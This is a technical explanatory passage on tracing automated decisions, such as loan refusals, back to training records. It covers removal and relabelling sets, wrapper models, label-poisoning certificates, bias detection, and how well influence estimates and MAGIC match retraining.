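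Some well-known results depend on very few people. In a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, removing a single household changed whether the estimated effect on business profits was positive or negative. Other findings held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed. Broderick and colleagues found that results can be fragile even in large, clean data sets, without gross outliers or a badly chosen model, when the effect is small compared with the noise. They recommend more care in applying fragile results to somewhat different populations, but not discarding them.

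The method also works on models closer to the bank's. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer from two AI models. The site ranks the models by fitting a form of logistic regression to these votes. Dropping 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first, which they confirmed by refitting the ranking without those votes.

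*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) offers a way to judge whether a set is surprisingly small. It derives a statistical test of whether the most influential group in a data set has more effect than ordinary sampling variation would produce. The test applies to least-squares regression, so a bank couldn't use it unchanged on a logistic credit model. It also doesn't address what a small set implies about the merits of a decision.

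### Why a search can miss a set

Adding up separate effects can also fail outright, and the five borrowers are enough to show it. Suppose the bank lent only above 0.3. Deleting A, B or C would lower the applicant's score, so the only useful candidates are D and E:

| Method | Score without D and E |
|---|---|
| Adding the two influence estimates | 0.160 |
| Adding the two exact leave-one-out effects | 0.259 |
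| Retraining without both | 0.556 |

The first algorithm would report that no removal set exists, even if it used exact effects for each borrower. Yet removing D and E together takes her far above the threshold. Deleting either one alone makes only a modest difference because the other still pulls the weight down.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification and give a formula for it in linear regression. If c records are identical and each has leverage h, removing all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For D and E, c is 2 and h is one third, so removing both has four times the effect of removing one. They also describe the opposite problem, cancellation, in which removing either of two records would help, but removing both helps less than removing the better one alone. They prove that either problem can make a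 search based on one fixed ranking pick the wrong records, even in linear regression when the effect of removing each record alone is known exactly.

These failures also occur in real data. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) examines a regression on gene activity in 65,539 mouse brain cells, where removing 172 particular cells reverses the direction of the estimated relationship. Removing up to 656 cells chosen by the methods that add up separate effects did not reverse it. The same methods failed on house prices in Ames, Iowa, where removing 3 of 340 houses would have reversed the result.

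A simple remedy is to delete the most influential record, retrain, score the remaining records again and repeat. In the example above, this removes D first, after which deleting E raises the score from 0.111 to 0.556. Hu and colleagues found that re-scoring after each removal beat the fixed ranking on average at every set size they tried, including for a logistic regression and a small neural network. Huang and Burt's team tested only linear regression, and a version of this search was the only method that never failed in their tests. It took 75 seconds on 75,000 records with 50 features, while the fixed ranking took a fraction of a second.

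Even this search can go wrong, because it never puts a record back. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five data points in which the most influential single point isn't among the three whose joint removal has the largest effect. A search that removes that point first can't reach the best set of three. The paper also offers a fast method that finds the most influential set for some regressions with one coefficient of interest, though not for classifiers in general.

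A person contesting a loan refusal doesn't need to find the smallest set of records whose removal would reverse it. If she finds 45 loans where 40 would have been enough, her argument is nearly as strong, and retraining the model once without the 45 shows whether the decision changes. It is harder for the bank to prove that no small set would change the decision. If it searches, finds nothing and declares the refusal robust, it may have missed a set because its search only added up the separate effects of removing each loan.

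### Wrapper boxes

Su and colleagues avoid most of the estimation by changing the model. They take a neural network that has finished training and keep everything up to its second-to-last layer, which turns each text into a list of numbers, its features. A simple classifier, the wrapper box, then makes the decision from those features in place of the network's own final step. They tried three kinds:

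- *Nearest neighbours*: find the five training records with the most similar features and take a majority vote of their labels.
- *Decision tree*: sort the records into groups using yes-or-no rules about the features, and take the majority label in the group where the new case lands.
- *Clusters*: divide the records into a few large clusters, and give the new case the majority label of the nearest one.

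In each design, anyone with the data can list the records that voted. The list explains the wrapper's decisions, not the original network's, so an organisation would have to use the wrapper to make its decisions. With nearest neighbours, overall accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original for all three networks in the main experiments, although one network missed noticeably more toxic statements than it had without the wrapper.

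To find a removal set for the nearest-neighbour version, the search deletes the closest record that shares the predicted label, retakes the vote among the new five, and repeats this until the majority changes. This takes less than a second because nothing has to be retrained. Su and colleagues compared it on two data sets with Yang's algorithms, which they ran on a logistic regression using the same network features. One data set contained 6,980 training statements labelled toxic or harmless. The other contained 549,361 pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

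| Method | Toxic statements: cases with a verified set | Median size | Sentence pairs: cases with a verified set | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, first algorithm | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |
| Yang, second algorithm | 26% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Clusters | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |

The comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbours. Yang's method was designed for two outcomes and a threshold, but the sentence pairs have three outcomes. It proposed a set for 90% of those cases, and almost none of the sets worked. The median sizes aren't comparable either, because each covers only the cases that a method solved, and a method that solved a quarter of them probably solved the easy ones. The cluster results show that a method can succeed in every case and still not be useful, because a person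 who has to discredit 6,377 of 6,980 records has no argument.

The median case in the toxicity data needed 211 deletions before three of the five nearest records had a different label from the original decision. Only five records vote on any one case, but discrediting those five would usually not change the decision, because the next five would take their place, and in a typical case most of them have the same label.

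Su and colleagues point out that none of these methods guarantees that the set it finds is the smallest possible or the only one. With nearest neighbours and two labels, having more than one such set is fairly harmless. In a case that needs 211 deletions, deleting any 211 of 213 particular records changes the decision. There are therefore 22,578 equally small sets, but any two of them share at least 209 records, unlike with D and E, where the two sets shared none.

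Su and colleagues state a larger caveat. The network learned its features from all the training records, including the ones that the search later removed. Their check removes those records from the vote but leaves the features unchanged. If those 211 statements had never existed, the network would have learned slightly different features, and other records might have been the nearest. "Verified" in the table therefore means verified only for the wrapper. Yang's experiments didn't have this problem, because the word counts and the ready-made BERT features didn't depend on the records being removed. An organisation could solve the problem for one disputed case by retraining the network without the set, but that would take a full training run.

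### Provenance networks

*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) trains a neural network to identify a training record as part of its output. In the simplest version, the network has one output for every training record and learns to match each training image to its own output. For a new image, it selects the record that fits best and predicts that record's label.

A network trained only to recognise individual images classifies new ones poorly. It got 30% right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy rose to 65% when the training target was a different image from the same category half the time, but the network then identified only 47% of its own training images correctly. In a second design, one branch of the network predicts the category and another identifies a record. The best version classified 83% of the photographs correctly.

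The second design is less useful than it looks to a person contesting a decision, because one branch predicts the category and the other names the record. The named record may resemble the new case without having had any particular effect on the decision. The reported accuracy for naming records measures how well the network recognises its training images. It doesn't measure whether deleting the named record would change the prediction, which is what a removal set is supposed to establish.

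The network's size is a further obstacle. For 60,000 training images, the final layer alone of the simplest version needs about 123 million parameters. Kayyam and colleagues suggest training on a representative part of the data. Trained on 30% of a collection of handwritten digits, the network still classified 98.9% of new digits correctly. An organisation that did this with loan records would have to choose which borrowers' records to keep, and an applicant could reasonably ask how it chose.

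## Can biased or mistaken labels be shown to have caused the decision?

A person contesting a decision has a stronger case against a training record with the wrong label than against one that merely seems irrelevant, because the original file can show the mistake. Asking the bank to correct the label is also a smaller request than asking it to delete the record.

Labels can also carry past discrimination into a model. "Repaid" and "defaulted" describe events, but many models learn from earlier decisions, such as which applicants a loan officer approved. A label of that kind can match the file and still be unjust. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) defines label bias as training on stand-ins that systematically diverge from the outcome of interest, and notes that the true outcome is often unavailable. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias,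 and Proxies* (2025), biased labels harmed fairness considerably more than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group did. Their main effect was on how many of that group's good candidates the model recognised.

### The minimal relabelling set

The minimal relabelling set is the smallest group of training records whose labels would have to be changed for a given decision to change. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu adapt the simpler of the two searches for removal sets, changing only the formula for a single record's effect. Relabelling takes away the loss on the old label and adds the loss on the new one, so the estimated change in the applicant's score is

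∇f(w)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (∇Lᵢ(w, old label) − ∇Lᵢ(w, new label))

In a logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the estimated effect of deleting a record is proportional to the model's error on it, while the estimated effect of relabelling it is proportional to the distance between the labels, which is always 1. If the model gave a repaid loan a 0.9 probability of repayment, the error is 0.1, so relabelling that loan has ten times the estimated effect of deleting it. Relabelling sets are therefore smaller. On data with 21,120 training loans, they averaged 67 records, compared with 440 for the better of the two removal searches.

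In the five-borrower example, the estimated effect of relabelling is also exact, because the curvature depends only on incomes and stays at 27. Relabelling D as "repaid" changes the weight from −1/27 to 5/27 and raises the applicant's score to +0.185. If the bank lends only above 0.3, that is not enough, but relabelling both D and E raises the score to 11/27, or 0.407. Adding their separate effects predicts the same score, although this method failed badly for deletions.

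Logistic regression is a little less convenient, and Yang, Xu and Yu checked their sets by retraining. The ranges below cover two kinds of text features, and the percentages are shares of all test cases.

| Task | Set proposed | Change confirmed by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 61% | 49% |
| Film reviews | 100% | 72–73% |
| Essays | 76–77% | 39–40% |
| Hate speech | 99% | 86–87% |
| Tweets | 100% | 68–75% |

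The paper's table doesn't support the claim in its abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction". The search proposed no set of points for 39% of the loan cases, and a fifth of the sets it did propose failed to flip the prediction. For film reviews, the average set was about 2% of the data. The body of the paper uses the more cautious word "usually".

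### Tests with planted errors

A small set of training records helps a person contesting a decision only if the labels in it are wrong. Yang, Xu and Yu tested this by planting errors. In one example, they flipped 1,000 of the 9,632 labels in the hate-speech data, and the model then classed a harmless post about people who pay wages as hateful. Relabelling a single training record would have corrected the classification. That record was the word "Worker", plainly mislabelled as "hate".

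They also planted discrimination in the loan data. They gave 40% of borrowers a meaningless tag X and the rest tag Y, then relabelled 90% of the qualified tag X borrowers as defaulters. After training a model, they looked for relabelling sets for the people it misclassified. The planted records made up 60% of the sets for people with tag X and 23% for people with tag Y.

The original loans were split about evenly between the two labels, so the planted records were roughly 18% of the data and about a quarter of the records labelled "default". The 23% is close to what someone would get by picking defaults at random, while the 60% is well above it. The method detected the discrimination, but the discrimination was extreme, and two in five records in the wronged group's sets were unrelated to it. The test also covered only people whom the researchers knew the model had got wrong, whereas someone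 contesting a real decision doesn't know whether the model got her case wrong.

Relabelling did less well in a further test, in which 30% of all training labels were flipped at random. The average relabelling set for a misclassified loan applicant contained 11.6 wrong labels and 22.9 correct ones, so 34% were wrong, barely more than the 30% expected by chance. The better removal search returned 45.6 wrong labels and 27.0 correct ones, or 63% wrong. Yang, Xu and Yu present the smaller set as less work for whoever has to investigate, but on the loan data an investigator would find more errors per record checked by starting from the removal set. This is probably because the model tends to make large errors on wrongly labelled records, which raises their deletion effects but not their relabelling effects. On hate speech, though, both searches returned mostly wrong labels, 87% for relabelling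 and 83% for removal.

### Counting the labels exactly

For linear regression, estimates are unnecessary. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, write a person's score as a weighted sum of all the training labels:

score = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

The weights z depend only on the features. For the applicant in the five-borrower example, they are −1/27 for A, 2/27 each for B and C, and 3/27 each for D and E. Flipping a borrower's label from −1 to +1 changes her score by twice that borrower's weight. Making the permitted flips in order, starting with the one that moves her score most towards the opposite decision and stopping when the decision changes, gives the smallest relabelling set.

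Meyer and colleagues applied this to US mortgage applications, where the label is the lender's past decision, and to predictions of whether people in Wisconsin earn more than $50,000. If 0.1% of the labels might be wrong, 6.1% of the mortgage predictions and 8.9% of the income predictions could change. If 1% might be wrong, the figures rise to 38.7% and 49.3%. These are worst cases, in which the wrong labels are the ones that most affect the prediction for the person concerned. Errors scattered at random would usually change far fewer predictions.

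The answer also depends heavily on which labels are in doubt. With 12% of the income labels open to change, no prediction was safe. When the researchers allowed changes only to Black people's labels, and only from low income to high, more than 95% of predictions were safe, largely because fewer than 2% of the records described Black people. When they allowed changes only to White people's labels, from high to low, just over 60% were safe. Both restrictions are based on the same suspicion, that employers paid White people more than equally qualified Black people. An expert for the applicant and an expert for the bank could each pick the version that suits their side. Meyer and colleagues accept that the choice is a value judgement with no single right answer.

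### Certificates

The same calculation can help the organisation. If the smallest set of labels that changes a decision has 301 labels, changing any 300 is guaranteed to leave the decision the same. Computer scientists call this guarantee a certificate, and developed it mainly to protect models against attackers who tamper with labels.

Certificates are much harder to obtain for neural networks, because new labels change the features the network learns. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gave the first exact certificates, for very wide networks, but the method has to solve a difficult search problem over combinations of labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts that method's practical limit at 20 to 40 labels in total.

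In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) made the calculation fast enough for 50,000 images. They rely on the result that an infinitely wide network predicts like a weighted vote of its training records, with weights that reflect how similar each record is to the new case. They prove that under strong enough regularisation these weights no longer depend on the labels. When there are two possible outcomes, one can then flip the labels of the records that support the prediction, starting with the heaviest, and count how many flips it takes to change the prediction, as in the linear case. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, some correct predictions provably would not change if 1,000 labels, or 2% of the data, were flipped.

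Another approach splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote, so that one wrong label can affect only one vote. Earlier certificates were based on the assumption that one flipped label was always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each model can withstand. In one comparison, a vote of 10 models withstood a median of 219 flips, against 173 for a vote of 1,000 models.

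A bank could use a certificate to answer a complaint about labels. Suppose it audits a random sample of its 20,000 loans and estimates that 1% of the labels, about 200, are wrong. If the refusal is certified against 300 label changes, wrong labels didn't decide it. They may have done so if it is certified against only 50. But these certificates are only approximately valid for real networks, which have finite width, and the strong regularisation may reduce accuracy. Mohgaonkar's team tested them on images, not loans. A certificate also doesn't cover wrong incomes in the records or borrowers missing from the data.

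### Counterfactual datasets

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, work with ordinary neural networks and test every candidate set of labels by retraining. A counterfactual dataset is a copy of the training data with a few labels changed, on which the retrained network decides one person's case differently. They search for it in five steps:

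1. Train the network on the original data and note its prediction for the person.
2. Apply two filters. One selects the people to examine, for example those whose prediction stays the same when their sex or race is switched, so that a test of features alone would find nothing wrong. The other selects the training records whose labels may change, for example people of the same group and with the same outcome as the person.
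3. Fit a linear regression to the same data as a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the network. Rank the records by the size of their weights z in the person's score, as in Meyer's calculation.
4. Rank the records again by how similarly the network processes them. Each hidden neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, and inputs that activate the same neurons pass through the same linear piece of the network. The similarity score is the share of neurons that match, with more weight on those near the output.
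5. Average the two rankings, change the top label, retrain and check the prediction. If it hasn't changed, try other labels or more of them, up to a fixed limit.

They examined more than 1,100 people in seven data sets that fairness researchers often use. On the three smallest, they allowed one label to change, so they could try every eligible label and count how many predictions could change. On the four larger ones, they allowed changes to about 0.1% of the labels.

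| Data | Training records | Labels allowed to change | People examined | Prediction changed | Changed by random choice of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 of a possible 3 | 1 |
| Students | 389 | 1 | 121 | 20 of a possible 24 | 13 |
| German credit | 600 | 1 | 182 | 38 of a possible 38 | 17 |
| Reoffending | 3,702 | 4 | 200 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit card default | 18,000 | 18 | 200 | 18 | 5 |
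| Bank marketing | 18,292 | 19 | 200 | 24 | 9 |
| Income | 27,132 | 28 | 200 | 44 | 15 |

In the German credit data, the prediction for about one in five of the people examined depended on a single label out of 600. The search found all 38 of these cases while trying at most a tenth of the eligible labels. This success was mostly due to the linear surrogate, which on its own also found all 38 cases, and 18 of the 24 among the students. On the larger data sets, the search succeeded for 9% to 22% of people. The true share is probably higher, since nobody could check every combination.

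Kim and colleagues also tried four versions of the influence function but abandoned them. On the student data, these versions took from just under one hour to about 70 hours per person, before any retraining, while the new search took about four seconds, including retraining. The long times probably reflect the software more than the method, because the network has only about 2,300 parameters and a laptop can invert a Hessian of that size in seconds. Yang, Xu and Yu needed only 64 milliseconds per loan applicant, but their model was a logistic regression. Kim and colleagues also describe influence functions as less effective than their own method, but they don't report the success rates of influence functions in their results.

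Chance in training matters more for a person contesting a decision. Kim's team fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the records. The original and retrained networks therefore differed only in their labels, so the change in that run can be attributed to the labels. This doesn't show that the change would occur with another seed. An applicant close to the threshold might get a different answer with a new seed even if no labels were changed.

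The last column shows that changing eligible labels at random, with the same number of attempts (up to 280 retrainings per person on the income data), reversed the prediction for 5 to 15 people in every 200. Some of these predictions may have been unstable. A person contesting a decision would have stronger evidence if she had the network retrained with, say, 50 random seeds on the original labels and the same 50 on the changed ones. If it approved her in 4 runs with the original labels and 45 with the changed ones, the labels would clearly matter.

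### Tracing a disparity to groups of records

Some complaints concern a pattern, such as a model that refuses young people more often than older ones. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built a system called Gopher that traces such a gap to parts of the training data. It scores a group of records by how much of the gap disappears when the group is removed and the model retrained:

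responsibility = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

Gopher considers only groups of records that can be described briefly, such as "women aged 45 or over", because a list of several hundred records means little to most readers. It estimates the effect of removing each group with a more accurate version of the influence function, which accounts for interactions between records. Retraining the model without the groups it reports then gives their true effect.

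On the German credit data, the model favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the records, and removing them closed 55.2% of the gap between older and younger people. Pradhan and colleagues call any group whose removal narrows the gap without reversing it a "root cause". That term is too strong here. The gap narrowed because most older people in the data were labelled "low risk", and those labels may have been accurate. Pradhan's team say only that such records may contain errors and need attention.

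Pradhan's team used income data with a known fault. For married people, the income field reported the whole household's income, and most of the married people were men, so men appeared to earn more than they did. Gopher's results pointed towards marital status and gender, but researchers knew about the fault from studying how the data had been collected. The estimates also greatly understated the real effects for the neural network that the team trained on these data.

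Later work has extended the approach to other models and remedies. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) handles models made of many decision trees. It uses machine unlearning instead of retraining, and the resulting gap between groups was almost the same as after full retraining, even for large groups of records. *IFFair* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate each record's effect on the two groups, then reweights the records instead of deleting any. A developer could use either method to reduce a disparity, but the evidence for one applicant is indirect, because a change that halves the gap between young and old may not change her own refusal.

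### Showing that the labels are biased

None of these searches shows that the labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues, for instance, use filters to restrict the changes to records that someone suspects, but they leave the choice of filters to social scientists. Evidence of bias has to come from elsewhere, and Meyer and colleagues point out that it is hard to get. Economists can be confident that employers discriminate in pay without being able to tell whether a particular salary was affected.

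Wrong labels can sometimes be detected statistically. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took images of handwritten 4s and 9s and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then scored every training image by how much it had contributed to the model's mistakes. At one cut-off, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.4% of the others, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled. On chest X-rays, the wrong labels only tended to score higher.

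The planted errors were scattered at random among thousands of correctly labelled 9s that contradicted them. Real discrimination may be more consistent. If loan officers refused nearly every applicant from one district, the refusals would be consistent with one another, the model would fit them well, and none would look like an outlier. The method also starts from the model's known mistakes, so it needs test cases with trustworthy labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows that corrupted labels can hide a growing gap in performance between groups. In one experiment with photographs of faces, the researchers corrupted more and more of one group's labels. The true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%, while the gap measured against the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%.

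Comparing people gives more direct evidence. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *AIM*, treat a training record as biased if comparable people from another group credibly received a different label. If a loan officer refused a woman, the method finds men with similar files and calculates the weighted share who got loans. A man gets more weight if his file is closer to hers and if other men like him got the same answer, so that a single lucky approval doesn't determine the score. If ten men are equally similar and equally credible, and eight got loans, her refusal scores 0.8. An investigator can then read the eight files to check whether the comparison is fair.

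The score is reliable only if the recorded features are complete, since the officer may have had a legitimate reason that was not recorded. It is also meaningful only for labels that record decisions. If the label is "defaulted", a difference between similar men and women may reflect what they did rather than how anyone treated them.

The features can be a product of discrimination too. If employers underpaid a woman, comparing her with men on the same low income hides part of the discrimination. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) therefore estimates what a complainant's file would have looked like had she been a man, and compares her with men whose files resemble that version. The organisation can dispute the assumptions this requires about how sex affects income and the other features. The method was designed to examine a model's decisions, but an investigator could also apply it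 to the past human decisions in the training data.

Suppose such a comparison, backed by the files, identifies 90 women whom loan officers should have approved. The applicant can then ask the bank to change all 90 labels and retrain the model, whether or not any of the 90 appeared in her relabelling set. If the retrained model approves her, she has evidence both that the labels were biased and that they affected her. If it still refuses her, the 90 women were still discriminated against, but correcting their labels alone would not have got her the loan.

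## How accurate are the traces, and for which models?

A bank can retrain a simple credit model in seconds, so it can check any claim about which records decided a refusal. Retraining a large neural network may take weeks, so a person contesting its decision may have only an estimate of which records mattered. The value of that estimate depends on how well the same method has predicted the results of actual retraining on similar models.

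### Three tests

The oldest test compares estimates with leave-one-out retraining. Researchers estimate the effect of deleting each of a few dozen records, then retrain the model without each one in turn and measure the actual effect. They usually report the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects, which is 1 if both put the records in the same order, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

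In a neural network, one record's effect is often too small to measure, so most recent tests remove many records at once. The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which came in with TRAK. For the loan applicant, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing half of the records.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and note her probability of repayment.
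3. For each subset, add up the attribution method's estimates for the records in it, which predicts whether her probability will be high or low.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the real results across the 100 subsets.

Researchers then average this over many test cases. An LDS near 1 means the method accurately predicts which subsets would help her and which would hurt her, while a score near 0 means it does no better than guessing.

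Even a method with an LDS of 1 can be wrong about the decision. Suppose it predicts probabilities of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.79 after three removals, and retraining gives 0.75, 0.78 and 0.81. The order is right, but the method wrongly predicts that the third removal would not have got her the loan. The LDS also measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, whereas a removal set consists of the records with the largest estimated effects. Predictions can also be poor for some people even when the average LDS is high.

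The third test checks a chosen group of records by retraining, as Yang's team did with their removal sets. It comes closest to what a person contesting a decision needs. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses this check and the LDS on the language model GPT-2. For the retraining check, it ranks blocks of training text by their combined influence on 50 test passages and then retrains the model.

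Some studies instead plant wrong labels in the training data and count how many the method finds. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) note in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that researchers often resort to such tests because influence estimates match retraining poorly in neural networks. Finding planted errors is weak evidence that a trace is right. When Nautiyal planted errors, attribution found them no better than simpler measures such as the size of each record's gradient.

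### Where the errors come from

Influence estimates assume that the loss is convex. This is not true of neural networks, so retraining without one record may end at a different low point of the loss. Damping, the constant added to the curvature, increases the mismatch between the estimate and the retrained model because it acts as a penalty for moving away from the original low point.

Stopping training early causes another kind of error. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained a network with 25.5 million parameters on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, then trained it for two more passes through the same data without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test photograph and rose by 0.066 on another. If they had removed a photograph before those passes, they could easily have mistaken the effect of longer training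 for the effect of the removal. Bae and colleagues think the influence function may be more informative than retraining here, because it leaves out the effect of extra training.

Interactions between records in a group are a problem even for simple models, as the case of borrowers D and E showed. Bae and colleagues found that in neural networks, the error from extending a straight line grew sharply as they removed more records, and the new low point was more likely to be far from the old one.

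Random seeds may be the most serious obstacle. Vary and colleagues trained ResNet-9, an image network, 12,000 times, using 40 seeds on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. For a typical test image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between halves. The choice of seed therefore mattered more than which 25,000 of the 50,000 photographs the network learned from. For two language models, BERT and GPT-2, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39, probably lower because every run started from the same pretrained parameters.

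If the effects of separate records simply add up, and each of n records has an even chance of being in the training half, a typical record's effect is roughly 2/√n times the standard deviation between halves. For 50,000 photographs, this effect is 0.009, while the standard deviation between seeds is √3.43, or 1.85, which is about 200 times as large. For BERT, which also had 50,000 training records, the ratio is about 50. The most influential records have much larger effects, but a single retraining without one of them could still give a misleading answer.

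Seeds also distort the tests themselves. If λ is the ratio of the two variances and researchers average R retrainings for each subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

With λ at 3.43, even a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with the usual five, so a low published LDS is partly due to the test itself. The formula behind these figures is for the ordinary correlation, but the rank version behaves much the same.

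The estimates also vary between training runs that use different random seeds. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a method whose estimates varied 64% less than those of LESS, an established method, across three training runs. Steadier estimates would make it harder for two experts to produce conflicting lists of records, although a method can still give the same wrong list every time.

### Early results: fragile estimates

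Koh and Liang had reported that influence estimates worked on one small neural network. Basu and colleagues tested several larger ones. For each network, they chose the test image on which it did worst and another on which its performance was in the middle of its range. They compared the estimates for the 40 most influential records with the results of retraining. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty for large parameters.

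| Network | Digits, worst case | Digits, middling case | Photographs, worst case | Photographs, middling case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Without weight decay, the smallest network's correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.35. But VGG13 did slightly better on photographs when trained without weight decay, so weight decay isn't a reliable remedy. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test photographs.

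Each figure in the table comes from a single test image, and the results varied a lot between images. On the small network, the correlation for the most influential records ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. Someone contesting a decision couldn't tell from a good average whether the trace of her own case was accurate. The estimates were also much less accurate for records further down the ranking, so a bank using them to argue that a particular record had *not* mattered would have weaker evidence than an applicant arguing that a top-ranked record had.

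Basu and colleagues briefly continued training from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch, and found in a comparison that the two approaches gave similar results. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) later re-examined these experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

### What the influence function estimates in a neural network

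Bae and colleagues did retrain from scratch, and found even worse agreement than Basu's team. They deleted 20 randomly chosen records, one at a time. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlations between the estimated and real changes in loss were between −0.08 and 0.12. A worse result is not surprising, because random records have smaller effects than the highly ranked ones that Basu's team tested. Twenty deletions are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. For regularised logistic regression on two medical data sets, by contrast, the errors were all very small.

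They then showed that the estimates closely match a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of adjusting the finished network to fit one record less well, while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their old values. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.99 for the same five networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this reinterpretation when it applied the method to large language models.

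Bae's team conclude that influence functions are better described as accurate answers to a different question than as fragile. They estimate how a finished network's output would change if it were adjusted to fit a record less well. That is reasonable for an engineer looking for suspicious records. It is less helpful in a dispute, where the applicant usually claims that the bank would have lent to her if it had never used a certain loan. Adjusting the finished network to fit that loan less well might raise her probability of approval, but a network trained from scratch without the loan might still refuse her.

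### Differentiating through training

The best recent results come from full unrolling, which gives the exact rate at which a prediction changes with each record's weight over the whole training run. The REPLAY algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), makes this feasible for models with up to two billion parameters. It works backwards from the finished model to the first training step and keeps few intermediate copies of the parameters in memory.

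Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY for data attribution in *MAGIC*. Most earlier methods predict average behaviour over many seeds, but MAGIC fixes every source of randomness and predicts how one particular model, such as the one used to refuse the applicant, would have behaved if its training data had been different.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. The comparison is a little hard on those methods, which aim at average behaviour, but MAGIC's predictions were also roughly the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were not even of the right order of magnitude. (EK-FAC is a version of the influence function with a cheaper approximation of the curvature.)

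*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* tested MAGIC again on two models. It shares an author with the MAGIC paper, so it is not an independent check. The table compares its results with a recent result for EK-FAC.

| Model and data traced | Parameters | Method | Data removed | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, all 50,000 photographs | 10 million | MAGIC | 1% | 0.91 | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* |
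| The same | 10 million | MAGIC | 5% | 0.78 | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* |
| Small language model, 2,048 fine-tuning passages | 92 million | MAGIC | 1% or 5% | Over 0.99 | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuning instructions | About 2 billion | MAGIC | 1% | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| GPT-2, 4,656 fine-tuning passages | 124 million | EK-FAC, ten models | 50% | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |

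Training noise explains little of EK-FAC's shortfall, since correcting for it with the formula above would raise its score only from 0.46 to about 0.48. But removing half of the data is a harder test than removing 1%. MAGIC's accuracy falls as the removed share grows, because it extrapolates linearly from the original model.

For a single disputed decision, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model once. The approximations in *Sketched Metadifferentiation* that use less computation were much less accurate. With 500 test cases and a fifth or less of the computation, the best of them had an LDS of 0.34 to 0.55 when 1% of the data was missing. Such approximations might help an auditor look for patterns, but would be a poor basis for one person's complaint.

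The main obstacle is that the developer has to prepare for MAGIC before training. An expert must be able to repeat the original run exactly, with the same seeds and order of records. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in a record's weight has a steady, predictable effect on the result. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth variant can take work. If the developer trained the disputed model with a routine that wasn't smooth, an expert who later switched to a smooth variant would be tracing a different model. One workaround is to trace only the data used after the first few hundred steps, but this leaves the effect of the earlier data unknown.

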